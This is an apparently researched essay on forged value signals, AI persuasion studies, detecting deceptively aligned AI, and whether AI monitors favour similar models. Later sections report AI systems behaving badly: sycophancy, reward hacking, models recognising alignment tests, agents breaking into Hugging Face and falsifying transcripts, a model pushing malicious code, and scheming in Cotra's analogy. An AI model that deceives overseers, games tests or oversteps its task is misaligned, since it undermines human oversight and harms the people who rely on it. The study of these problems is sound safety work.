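Newcomers lose most when a good letter is no longer a trusted signal. In the later part of Galdin and Silbert's data, 84% of the workers who applied had never been hired through the site. Workers can't get reviews until they've had a job, so a good letter was one of the few ways newcomers could compete with people who had hundreds of reviews.

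It is unclear how good a substitute reputation is. It predicted five-star jobs both before and after ChatGPT, so employers were right to use it. But Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation, country and speed of response together explain only about 3% of the differences in the ability that proposals used to reveal. An employer who looks only at reputation will miss many able people. Cui and colleagues also point out that first-time job seekers and college applicants may not have any comparable record.

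### Preferring what seems human-made

Some readers reward work they believe was done without AI. In the second Dutch experiment, some recruiters knew exactly which letters were written with ChatGPT, while others knew only that some were. The first group rated strong letters written without ChatGPT about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than the second group did. The two groups' ratings of strong letters written with ChatGPT did not reliably differ.

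Abbas Nejad and colleagues conclude that recruiters reward people for not using AI rather than penalising those who do. But recruiters who knew for certain that a strong letter was human-written did not rate it reliably higher than recruiters who knew nothing about the experiment, so knowing this may mainly have removed suspicion. The experiment also used only four strong letters, two of each kind, so their quirks could have affected the result.

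Without reliable information about who used AI, this preference harms honest people. Those who write their own letters can't prove it, and those who admit to using AI may lose out to those who hide it. Even a strong applicant who used AI only to correct grammar might do better not to say so.

### From cover letters to shared values

There seems to be no comparable study of value signals, so applying these findings to them is inference. If language models make it easy to write the right jokes and allusions, people may give them less weight in messages from strangers. People may adjust more slowly than employers did, because they get less feedback. Forgers will gain unwarranted trust until people adjust, and after that honest strangers will find it harder to show that they belong.

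Meeting in person may then count for more, because a model can write someone's messages but can't easily speak for them over dinner. This would favour people who live nearby and have free evenings over those who are ill, care for relatives or can't afford the train.

People may also rely more on someone they know to vouch for a stranger, since a person who vouches for a cheat risks their own reputation. Suppose 100 people apply to join a housing cooperative and 20 of them share its aims. Members can vouch for ten of those 20 and for five of the other 80. If the cooperative accepts only these 15, two thirds of its new members will share its aims, compared with a fifth of all applicants, but it will have turned away half of the applicants who share them. Vouching can still fail, as it did when respected leaders recommended fraudulent investments in good faith.

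Long shared history is even harder to forge, because it takes years to build. But, like an accent, it is better evidence of someone's past than of what they want now. A recent convert may care more about a church's teachings than lifelong members do, yet have no old friends there and get the hymns wrong. AI could help the convert put their convictions into words, but that won't help if the congregation no longer treats words as evidence of belief.

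Groups could limit the harm to honest outsiders with something like a trial contract. A newcomer might help at a food bank for a few weekends before anyone trusts them with the keys. This would give people without connections a way in and deter forgers who want a quick reward. It would not stop a patient forger, who could behave well until they had access to something worth stealing.

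## What persuasion evaluations measure and miss

A group deciding how carefully to vet newcomers would want to know how much an AI can gain by forging signals. The closest measure comes from persuasion evaluations, which test how much an AI system changes people's beliefs or actions. The best models now beat expert humans in these tests. But most of the tests measure how well a model argues once someone is listening, and few examine why people listen or whom they trust.

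### The standard design

In a typical evaluation, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discuss it with an AI instructed to change their minds, and then rate it again. A randomly chosen control group chats with an AI about something harmless instead, because people's answers can drift when they answer the same question twice. Suppose that average agreement rises from 48 to 62 among people who heard the arguments, and from 48 to 49 in the control group. The effect is 14 − 1 = 13 points.

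An average effect of 13 points could mean that everyone moved by 13 points, or that a quarter of people moved by 52 while the rest stayed where they were. It does not mean that 13% of people changed sides. Researchers who use other scales often report the effect in standard deviations, dividing it by a measure of how much people's answers vary.

Random assignment makes persuasion evaluations good evidence that the conversation changed people's answers. However, the researchers pay people to have the conversation and usually measure the result minutes later, so the design can't show whether anyone would have chosen to have that conversation or whether the change will last.

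### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments that compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. The analysis covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In three of the experiments, participants discussed one of ten UK policy proposals by text, typically for about 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI.

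The human persuaders included ordinary workers from Prolific and the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 such workers. They also included 19 professional canvassers and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose which proposals everyone would argue for, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

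| Human persuaders | Their effect on attitudes (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, see how far they had moved each person in earlier conversations, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The last two rows overstate how much it helped, because the AI's 4.1-point lead compares it with the debaters in the same experiment, while the other leads use the AI's average over three experiments. Measured the same way as the 4.1, the AI's lead before coaching was 6.0 points. The debaters themselves improved by about 1 point, which could easily have been chance.

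In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21p and the canvassers by 7p. A donation is better evidence of persuasion than a change of opinion, although giving away part of £1 is an easy decision.

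When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, most of the effect on attitudes had worn off. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked about Save the Children got another £1 to divide about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

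### Information or rapport

An AI might win these contests because it gives people more information or because people come to like it. To find out, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about 55 words per reply and wait about 92 seconds, close to the debaters' 54 words in about 95 seconds. Normally, it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second. Under these limits, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

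The slower AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points out of 100. Ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 to 7 points, and it seemed more human than before. If people had mainly been responding to the AI's charm, the ratings of understanding and enjoyment would probably have fallen the most.

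The human persuaders' results also suggest that facts mattered more than rapport. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied on facts. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. However, 13 averages are not many, and persuaders who make more claims may also differ in other ways.

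Claims did not have to be true to persuade. The total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. The correlation between the share of false claims and participants' sense that their partner had lied was 0.05.

Information was probably the main source of the AI's advantage over these people. But the slower AI still did as well as coached champions, and the experiment changed speed and length together. Long, instant replies may also leave people less time to think of objections. Tomaino found that people argue back less when they think their partner is an AI, which suggests that the lack of objections can itself matter.

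The experiments also could not show how well an AI would persuade people through rapport alone, because the team instructed it to persuade with information. In the donation experiment, participants rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. But they rated it higher on every question about how it had persuaded them, so those ratings may only reflect that it had convinced them.

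### What personalisation adds

Persuaders who know their audience can choose arguments to suit it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study led by Hackenburg and published in *Science*, tested whether tailoring arguments in this way makes models more persuasive. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed politics with 19 models, and that their attitudes moved by about 10 points on average.

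The researchers personalised the models in three ways:

- They added the participant's initial opinion, and the participant's explanation of it, to the model's instructions.
- They trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine facts about the participant, such as age, gender and political party.
- They trained a separate model on the same information to pick the reply most likely to persuade that participant.

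All this made models more persuasive, but the gains were small compared with those from using larger models or training them specifically to persuade. The methods that increased persuasion most also tended to increase the number of factual claims the models made.

These results are reassuring about fears that AI will find the perfect argument for each voter, but less so about forged value signals, because a model can know facts about someone without seeming to be like them. A model that knows a user is a 60-year-old Conservative might argue that a policy will save taxpayers money, but still not sound like one of her friends. The comparison may also understate what a model gains from knowing its audience. Models can infer a good deal about people from conversation, so even those that weren't given personal information could have adapted to the user.

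### Trusting an AI that lies

An evaluation that measures only changes in belief can miss a change in trust. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured both in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue either for or against it.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all of its safeguards removed. The model raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against. When it argued for the theory, 26.5% of its checkable claims were clearly false, compared with 11.8% when it argued against.

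Both groups trusted AI more afterwards. On a seven-point scale, trust rose by 0.52 among people who had heard the case for the conspiracy and by 0.37 among those who had heard the case against. The difference is only 0.09 standard deviations, and Costello and colleagues had not planned this comparison. A second experiment with ordinary GPT-4o found a difference of the same size that was not statistically significant (p = .078). In a sentence about all four experiments combined, the paper describes the opposite group as more trusting. This is probably a mistake, because it contradicts the abstract and the results of the separate experiments.

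The larger difference was in how people saw the AI. Those who heard it argue for the conspiracy found the AI more collaborative and its arguments stronger, and they thought it no more biased. Costello and colleagues suggest that participants had chosen theories they found partly believable, so arguing for the theory affirmed their judgement and arguing against it challenged them. If so, agreement may have worked as a signal of shared values. But the AI that promoted conspiracies also told people more that was new to them, which could explain their higher opinion of it just as well.

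Even the smaller rise in trust matters if trust makes people easier to persuade later. Across the four experiments, people who already trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. Costello and colleagues did not test whether the extra trust from one conversation carries over to the next.

When a second conversation corrected the AI's false claims, belief in the conspiracy fell to 5.8 points below its starting level. Outside a study, however, an AI that lies to people is unlikely to follow up with a correction.

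### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Outside a study, people talk to AI about whatever they like. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot platform to test how much AI still persuades people in those conditions. They paid registered voters in three US states to use it, and after four weeks randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups.

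For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot could raise the subject only when it fit naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of them also had a single conversation with an AI that openly tried to change their minds about the policy.

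| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect, partly because many people never saw the hidden arguments. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it come up, even though the team had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings.

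Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who saw the arguments was 0.068 standard deviations, double the overall effect but about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Lack of exposure therefore explains a factor of about two, and the weakness of the arguments explains a factor of about five. When basic income came up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, while the open persuader wrote 212.

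Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey. Among people for whom the subject had a chance to come up in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect on those who encountered the arguments was 0.14. But these people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The hidden instructions had a larger effect when people were already discussing the subject the instructions targeted. In a separate test, the team paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media. A similar hidden instruction made their views of social media more favourable by 0.168 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.101 standard deviations three weeks later.

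Participants with the hidden persuader also seem to have been suspicious. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them, and they were less keen to continue using it or recommend it. Yet they trusted the platform as much as the other participants did, so an evaluation that used only a trust questionnaire would have missed their suspicions.

A determined company might do better, because the instructions were deliberately mild, the chatbot had no special training in persuasion, and participants knew they were in a study. Velez and colleagues reply that a company that pushed harder would be easier to catch, since outsiders can send a chatbot the same questions over time and look for a slant. They also chose an issue on which people should be fairly easy to persuade, and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. They would expect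 an even smaller effect on a more divisive issue.

The experiment tested hidden arguments and did not involve forged value signals. The chatbot always argued against the user's beliefs, so it never tried to win trust by agreeing first, which romance scammers do for weeks before they mention money.

### Trusted advice that changed nothing

Trust also does not guarantee influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize to give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and the rest decided alone. The researchers truthfully told participants whether their adviser was an AI or a human, though about a third of those with a human adviser did not believe it.

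Participants rated the AI as 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human advisers, and they found its advice more convincing. But their donations did not reliably differ, averaging £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice.

The AI may have changed little because it mostly went along with people. It affirmed participants' plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the team asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But in conversation, when it suggested an amount at all, the average was £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90.

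In this case the AI seems to have adapted its apparent priorities to each person it talked to. People who thought their adviser agreed with them also found the adviser less manipulative, whether it was a person or an AI. Agreement may have earned trust without changing donations, because an adviser who agrees with you gives you no reason to do anything differently. Nobody had asked the AI to persuade people, so the experiment can't show what would have happened if it had used their trust to push for a particular donation.

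The experiment could also have missed a modest effect. With about 140 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about £8 between those who consulted the AI and those who decided alone. The observed difference was £4.60.

### The dispute over real-world influence

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of AI persuasion in elections and found very little. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts in the 2026 US midterms, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. Tadepalli adds that OpenAI's first report on foreign influence campaigns that used its models covered five, none of which gained a real audience.

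Tadepalli argues that experiments measure "easy-mode persuasion", because participants have agreed to take part, will read long messages, and trust the AI by default. A campaign has to get people's attention first. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those kept talking for an hour or more. Out of 10,000 voters, that means 170 replies and 17 to 34 long conversations. Even if every reply had led to a 21-point shift, as in the open conversations about basic income, the campaign would have won over about 36 of the 10,000.

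Simon also thinks attention is the main obstacle. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 with traditional methods. The saving is modest because a campaign still has to pay to reach people, even if the conversation is cheap.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The failure of a video advert made with AI shows little about how well AI persuades in conversation. Polls can be wrong for many reasons. OpenAI can report only the influence campaigns that it catches, and a successful one might look just like a popular movement. Tadepalli also limits the argument to politics and social media.

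Other cases suggest that AI can help people gain trust they have not earned. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) refers to reports that state-linked groups have used AI to build false identities and get jobs as IT workers in Western companies. It also describes an incident in the summer of 2026 in which a model in a cybersecurity test went beyond its task and, among other things, tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. These cases show that people and models try to gain unearned trust, but not how often they succeed.

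The blogger Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, estimates in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026) that AI's real-world persuasive ability is between an ordinary person's and an ordinary professional's. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible real-world effects than to the experiments, but argues that experiments can understate what AI can do because researchers can't ethically let it lie and manipulate freely.

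Linch's example is the Reddit forum r/changemyview. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the forum's style, and the model did better than about 78% of the human writers. In the Zurich researchers' unauthorised experiment on the real forum, GPT-4o did better than about 98% of users. The invented identities in the Zurich experiment may explain some of the gap, but that experiment also had real users as judges instead of contractors.

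In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) responds to people who find the current evidence reassuring, arguing that AI could soon exceed even the best human persuaders. Linch also argues that persuasion includes much more than winning debates, such as building relationships and changing what people think others believe. Most of the laboratory evidence comes from single text conversations. If AI would have the most influence through long relationships, neither the impressive experimental results nor the disappointing election results can settle how dangerous AI persuasion is.

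How far this evidence applies to forged value signals probably depends on who starts the conversation. A political campaign has to interrupt people, and a hidden persuader has to wait for its subject to come up. But someone who asks a chatbot where to invest their savings has already raised the subject and is paying attention. Forged signals could then affect whether that person acts on the answer without checking it. We can't learn much about that effect from field experiments on politics.

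### How developers test for manipulation

AI developers test whether their models can persuade or manipulate people. OpenAI measures the quality of its models' arguments by comparing them with arguments from Reddit. In a benchmark Anthropic published in 2024, people read short arguments by humans or models and reported whether their opinions had changed. According to Linch's summary, Claude 3 and human writers were about equally persuasive. Neither test involves a conversation, so a model has little chance to build rapport.

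One of OpenAI's 2024 tests of its o1 model was closer to fraud. In it, one model played a con artist and tried to get a payment from another model playing the victim. The test measures an action, whether the victim pays, and is easy to repeat, but a simulated victim may not respond to a shared joke or a familiar accent as a person would.

Other tests measure whether a model will try to manipulate people. Costello and colleagues used the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, in which another model checks whether the AI tried to argue for its assigned position. When they asked four leading models to promote conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6 tried in 97% of conversations, Grok 4 in 94% and Gemini 3 Pro in 88%. GPT-5.2 tried in only 21%, and more often argued against the theory. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracies, but it remained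 about as good at arguing against them.

A rule against false claims would not stop a model from forging value signals. A fact-checker could catch an AI that says "I grew up in a village like yours", but the AI could also express fondness for the right hymns, or make a well-timed complaint about the council, without making any factual claim to check.

Developers also differ in how seriously they treat the risk. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities it tracks under its main safety framework and said it would address the risk through other policies. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. DeepMind's definition covers AI that changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, so a model that only gained people's trust would not meet it.

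None of the developers' tests described here measures trust or rapport. Academic studies increasingly do, but usually by asking participants about it at the end. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether they felt understood, Costello and colleagues asked about trust in AI, and Maier and colleagues compared ratings of trust with donations. A rating at the end can't show whether trust made people act, because people who have just changed their minds may rate the persuader more favorably as a result. To find out, researchers would have to vary the signals that produce trust, as a few studies of mirroring and friendliness have done, and then give the AI a chance to abuse that trust.

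### A test of forged value signals

The following design is only an illustration of how an evaluation could do this. Participants fill in a questionnaire about their values, and a week later each receives £10 and an AI adviser. The adviser recommends a fund, and participants decide how much of the £10 to put into it. The researchers vary two things at random:

| | Honest advice | Harmful advice |
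|---|---|---|
| **Matched signals** | Seems to share the participant's values and recommends a good fund | Seems to share the participant's values and recommends a bad fund |
| **Mismatched signals** | Seems to have different values and recommends a good fund | Seems to have different values and recommends a bad fund |

A £10 investment becomes £12 in the good fund and £5 in the bad one. Participants know that half of the advisers recommend bad funds. For 50p, they can check an independent rating that always reveals which fund they have.

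Someone who invests everything without checking ends up with £8.50 on average, which is worse than keeping the £10. Checking is the best choice, with an average of £10.45. Someone who checks has £9.50 left, which becomes £11.40 in a good fund or stays at £9.50 if they refuse a bad one.

The signals tell participants nothing about the advice, because matched advisers are honest exactly as often as mismatched ones. Their likelihood ratio is 1. Any extra trust that people place in a matched adviser is therefore unwarranted, and the researchers can measure it in three ways:

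- **Money entrusted:** how much participants put into the recommended fund.
- **Checking:** how many pay for the independent rating.
- **Reliance on bad advice:** how much participants with a harmful adviser put into the bad fund.

The advisers must be alike in everything except the signals. They should give the same number of facts at the same length and speed, or the test would again measure the effect of information. They should also be equally pleasant to talk to, unlike the chatbots in the mirroring experiment. Members of the participants' groups could read samples beforehand to check whether the matched signals are convincing. Adding an adviser with no particular signals would show whether matched signals attract people or mismatched ones put them off.

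The test needs enough people to detect a fairly small effect. Suppose that two groups have *n* people each and that their true averages differ by *d* standard deviations. The difference that the researchers observe will vary by chance, with a standard error of √(2/*n*) standard deviations. By the usual convention, a result counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of getting such a result, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes 2.8 in total. Setting *d* equal to 2.8 × √(2/*n*) and rearranging gives

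*n* = 2 × 2.8² / *d*²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations requires about 390 people per group (15.68 / 0.04 = 392). If the amounts people invest have a standard deviation of £3, this effect is 60p. About the same number per group would be enough to detect a drop in checking from 60% to 50%.

The total depends on which question the researchers want to answer:

| Question | People in each of the four groups | Total |
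|---|---|---|
| Do matched signals increase the money entrusted, whatever the advice? | 196 | 784 |
| Do matched signals increase reliance on bad advice? | 392 | 1,568 |
| Do matched signals affect investment more when the advice is bad than when it is good, by 0.2 standard deviations? | 784 | 3,136 |

The researchers can pool participants with honest and harmful advisers to answer the question in the first row, so each group needs only half as many people. The question in the second row matters most for safety, and only participants with harmful advisers can help answer it.

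A practice round with a neutral adviser would reduce the number of participants needed, because the researchers could then adjust for how trusting each person already is. If the amounts in the two rounds correlated at 0.7, the required sample size would fall from 392 to about 200.

The stakes would still be low, and participants would still be in a study. Researchers could make the study more like real life by letting people use the adviser for several weeks and choose when to ask about money. They would also have to cap the losses, repay them afterwards and tell participants which advisers had misled them.

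## What this means for detecting a deceptively aligned AI

The researchers running such a test would know which advisers were harmful because they wrote the instructions. The developers of a new model don't have that knowledge, and learn whether the model shares their aims mostly by watching how it behaves during training and testing. A deceptively aligned AI would behave as they want during that time while holding other aims, which it might act on once it had more freedom. Its apparent candour and concern would be forged value signals, and an overseer who judged it by its manner would trust it.

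Ajeya Cotra, who researches risks from AI, stated this problem early and clearly in a 2021 essay, *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*. She imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, using only interviews and trial tasks. Some candidates are saints, who want what is best for the child in the long run. Others are sycophants, who do whatever pleases the child now, or schemers, who want the company's money and power for themselves. All of them can do well in the interview, and a schemer has an incentive to talk like a saint until he controls the bank accounts.

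Checking the candidates' work would expose sycophants sooner than schemers, because a schemer can give correct answers for years. If the child asks whether a lemonade factory on the moon is a good idea, a sycophant says yes, and an honest accountant can show that the answer is wrong.

### Why an AI's manner may mean less than a person's

Many people get nervous and struggle to act normally when they lie. Evolution may have shaped these signs together with our ability to notice them. In the "red-beard" account of Frank's theory, a blush is informative because the guilt that causes it also discourages cheating. We know of no comparable link between an AI's manner and its aims. On a video call, an AI could hesitate and look embarrassed at the right moments because its training data contained people who did.

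We also judge what people are likely to know and do from what we have seen of them. Someone who passes a bar exam can probably handle an unfamiliar contract, and probably knows not to borrow from a client's account. Passing the same exam is weaker evidence of either in a model, because an AI can have some abilities without the others that usually accompany them in people. For example, an otherwise reliable model can mislabel a picture after changes that no human would notice. Some people think such errors show that AI systems have alien concepts, which would make their behaviour hard to predict in new situations. The errors may instead come from differences in how the systems process images, which would tell us little about their aims.

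Training makes the problem worse, because rewarding answers that people approve of can strengthen a model's signs of trustworthiness whatever its aims are.

A more radical argument is that text cannot pass on what makes people trustworthy. On this view, trust between people depends less on reading intentions than on how groups correct members who go wrong. People feel guilt, gossip about each other, and can let one betrayal outweigh years of honesty. In experiments published by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in 2002, people paid to punish those who contributed too little to a shared pot, even with nothing to gain, and cooperation collapsed when punishment was impossible. Nobody designed these reactions, and people have written down only a small part of how they work. Training on text would therefore miss most of them, and an AI also has no friends or standing to lose. Nor could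 anyone check whether an AI had acquired these reactions, because there is no full description to compare it with.

Neither argument rules out learning something from a model's behaviour. A signal can become informative without shared evolution. For example, we trust bridges because engineers have tested many like them. Even in humans, manner is weak evidence of honesty, since people are barely better than chance at telling lies from truths. Behaviour also includes much more than manner. We can check whether a model's code works and whether it left alone the files it was told not to touch, regardless of how sincere it sounds.

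Models can also learn more from examples than the argument about unwritten knowledge assumes. They picked up the vocabulary of closed groups without anyone listing it for them. Recognising a norm is different from being bound by it, which is a better point in the argument's favour. But people can do some of the correcting from outside, by retraining or withdrawing a model. They can also test for particular kinds of harm without a complete theory of trustworthiness. For example, they can test whether a model sabotages software if they know what sabotaged software looks like.

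Overseers can also study an AI in ways that are impossible with a person, by running thousands of copies through the same situation with one detail changed and by recording the computations behind every answer.

### A hundred sincere conversations

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is deceptive. If aligned and deceptive models both seem sincere in 95% of conversations, the likelihood ratio for a conversation that seems sincere is 95/95, or 1, so seeing one leaves the chance of deception at 10%. The overseer may well feel more confident after a hundred such conversations, but the chance is still 10%.

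Even a tiny difference between the two rates would help in principle. If deceptive models seemed sincere in only 94% of conversations, a hundred independent conversations that all seemed sincere would multiply the odds that the model is aligned by (95/94)¹⁰⁰, or about 2.9. The chance of deception would fall to 3.7%. But the overseer would have to know both rates very precisely, and nobody has a collection of naturally deceptive models from which to measure theirs.

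The conversations would also have to be independent, meaning that among deceptive models, passing one would not make passing the next more likely. Tests of a single model rarely meet this condition. Suppose there were a much better test, which every aligned model passes and a deceptive model has a 50% chance of passing. If the results are independent, a deceptive model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten tests in a row. But if half of all deceptive models recognise this kind of test and always pass, while the other half always fail, a model that passes once will pass every time, so the other nine tests provide no further evidence.

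| Tests passed | Chance of deception if results are independent | Chance of deception if the same models always pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 5.3% |

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by Google DeepMind researchers who study the internal workings of models, describes a case of this difficulty. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model might have been better behaved, or it might have recognised the tests, and more tests of the same kind could not have distinguished between the two. Anthropic's researchers instead altered the model's internal activity to make it less aware of being tested, then examined its behaviour.

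Tests also become less informative when they guide training. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that it is hard to tell whether companies have simply taught their models to game the benchmarks for alignment. If a developer keeps retraining a model until it stops seeming insincere, the final version will seem sincere whether the training changed its aims or only its manner.

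Different kinds of evidence are stronger together if they would fail for different reasons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates it "very unlikely" that the company's models have severe, unnoticed misalignment that is present across situations. It supports this with four claims, based on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, how these models were trained, and an assessment of their alignment. Each claim alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

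Combining four weaker arguments into a stronger one is reasonable if they are largely independent. But if models can recognise tests, the good results of earlier and current models could be misleading for the same reason. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

### What training for approval does

We have better evidence that training produces sycophants than that it produces schemers. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human approval makes models more accurate or only more convincing. People had a few minutes to judge the models' answers to questions about a long text and to programming problems. After the training, people approved of the answers more often, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the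 programming problems. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, but on the reading questions they had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

People with more time might have caught more of those models' errors. The models are also old, but the problem has persisted in newer systems. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company said a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The more recent ChatGPT-5.5 also went along with most people's plans in the experiment on donating lottery winnings.

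Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the misleading answers with a probe, a small program that checks a model's internal activity for a particular pattern. A probe that detected deliberately planted deception missed answers that had become misleading through training for approval. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports more success with reward hacking, a related problem in which a model scores well on a task by cheating, such as by finding the answer key. Goodfire, which sells tools for studying models, found a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour and built probes to detect it as it happens.

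Cheating may be easier to detect because it often involves information about the rule the model is breaking. A model that has only learned to sound convincing may have no internal record that its answer is wrong. If so, probes could catch some schemers but miss ordinary sycophancy. This is speculative, and reward hacking is very different from hiding one's aims throughout training.

Models have also hidden particular acts. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. This is better evidence of deception than a flattering answer, but it doesn't show that the agents had other aims all along. They may have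 picked up a habit of cheating on tests and concealed it because they expected a scorer to read the transcripts.

### When the judge is also an AI

Developers can't read everything their models write, so they use other models to help. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan. If models, like people, are more trusting of those that resemble them, monitors like this could trust similar models too much.

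*Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents* (Lee, 2026) tested whether models favour their own group. Each simulation had 20 agents running on the same model. Half belonged to an invented group called Kappa and half to another, Tilon. On each of 500 turns, one agent decided how to treat another, chosen at random. It could compliment the other agent, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral, gossip or criticise. Each choice changed the agents' trust scores, which ran from 0 to 1 and started at 0.5.

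All six models favoured their own group when the group names were visible, and none favoured either group when the names were hidden. The effect was strongest in Qwen3, whose agents' rates of complimenting and cooperating were each about 15 percentage points higher towards their own group. By the end, agents trusted their own group more, by 0.014 to 0.100 depending on the model. A log of what the agents did would not have revealed this, because they didn't criticise or gossip more but directed more of their friendly actions towards their own group.

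When the names were visible, agents mentioned the groups in 7% to 31% of their stated reasons, compared with about 1% at most when the names were hidden. A monitor that read the explanations would have had a clue that groups mattered, but most individual explanations would not have raised suspicion.

In *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust*, Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro (2025) tested shared values instead of group names. They told each of two copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash to treat one value, such as power, tradition or benevolence, as extremely important. The copies talked for ten turns about their hobbies or choosing a house together, then rated how much they could trust each other.

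| Values of the two agents | Trust after discussing a house, in English (1 to 5) | The same, in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Closely related | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Neither close nor opposed | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Opposed | 2.1 | 3.4 |

Neither study is much evidence of how well a monitor would work. Lee's agents were deciding whom to befriend and weren't asked to look for misconduct. All six models were small. The agents also saw their existing trust scores on every turn, so slight preferences could reinforce themselves. In the other study, each agent was told to care about one thing above all, so rating somebody with opposite priorities as a poor housemate might be good judgement. Both sets of agents may also have been imitating characters in stories. A monitor with clear instructions and examples of bad behaviour could be much less affected by shared values.

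The evidence on models as judges is more direct. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable. Shared mistakes could do more damage than favouritism, because a monitor may miss an error it would have made itself. Models can also overlook a speaker's motives buried in a long transcript.

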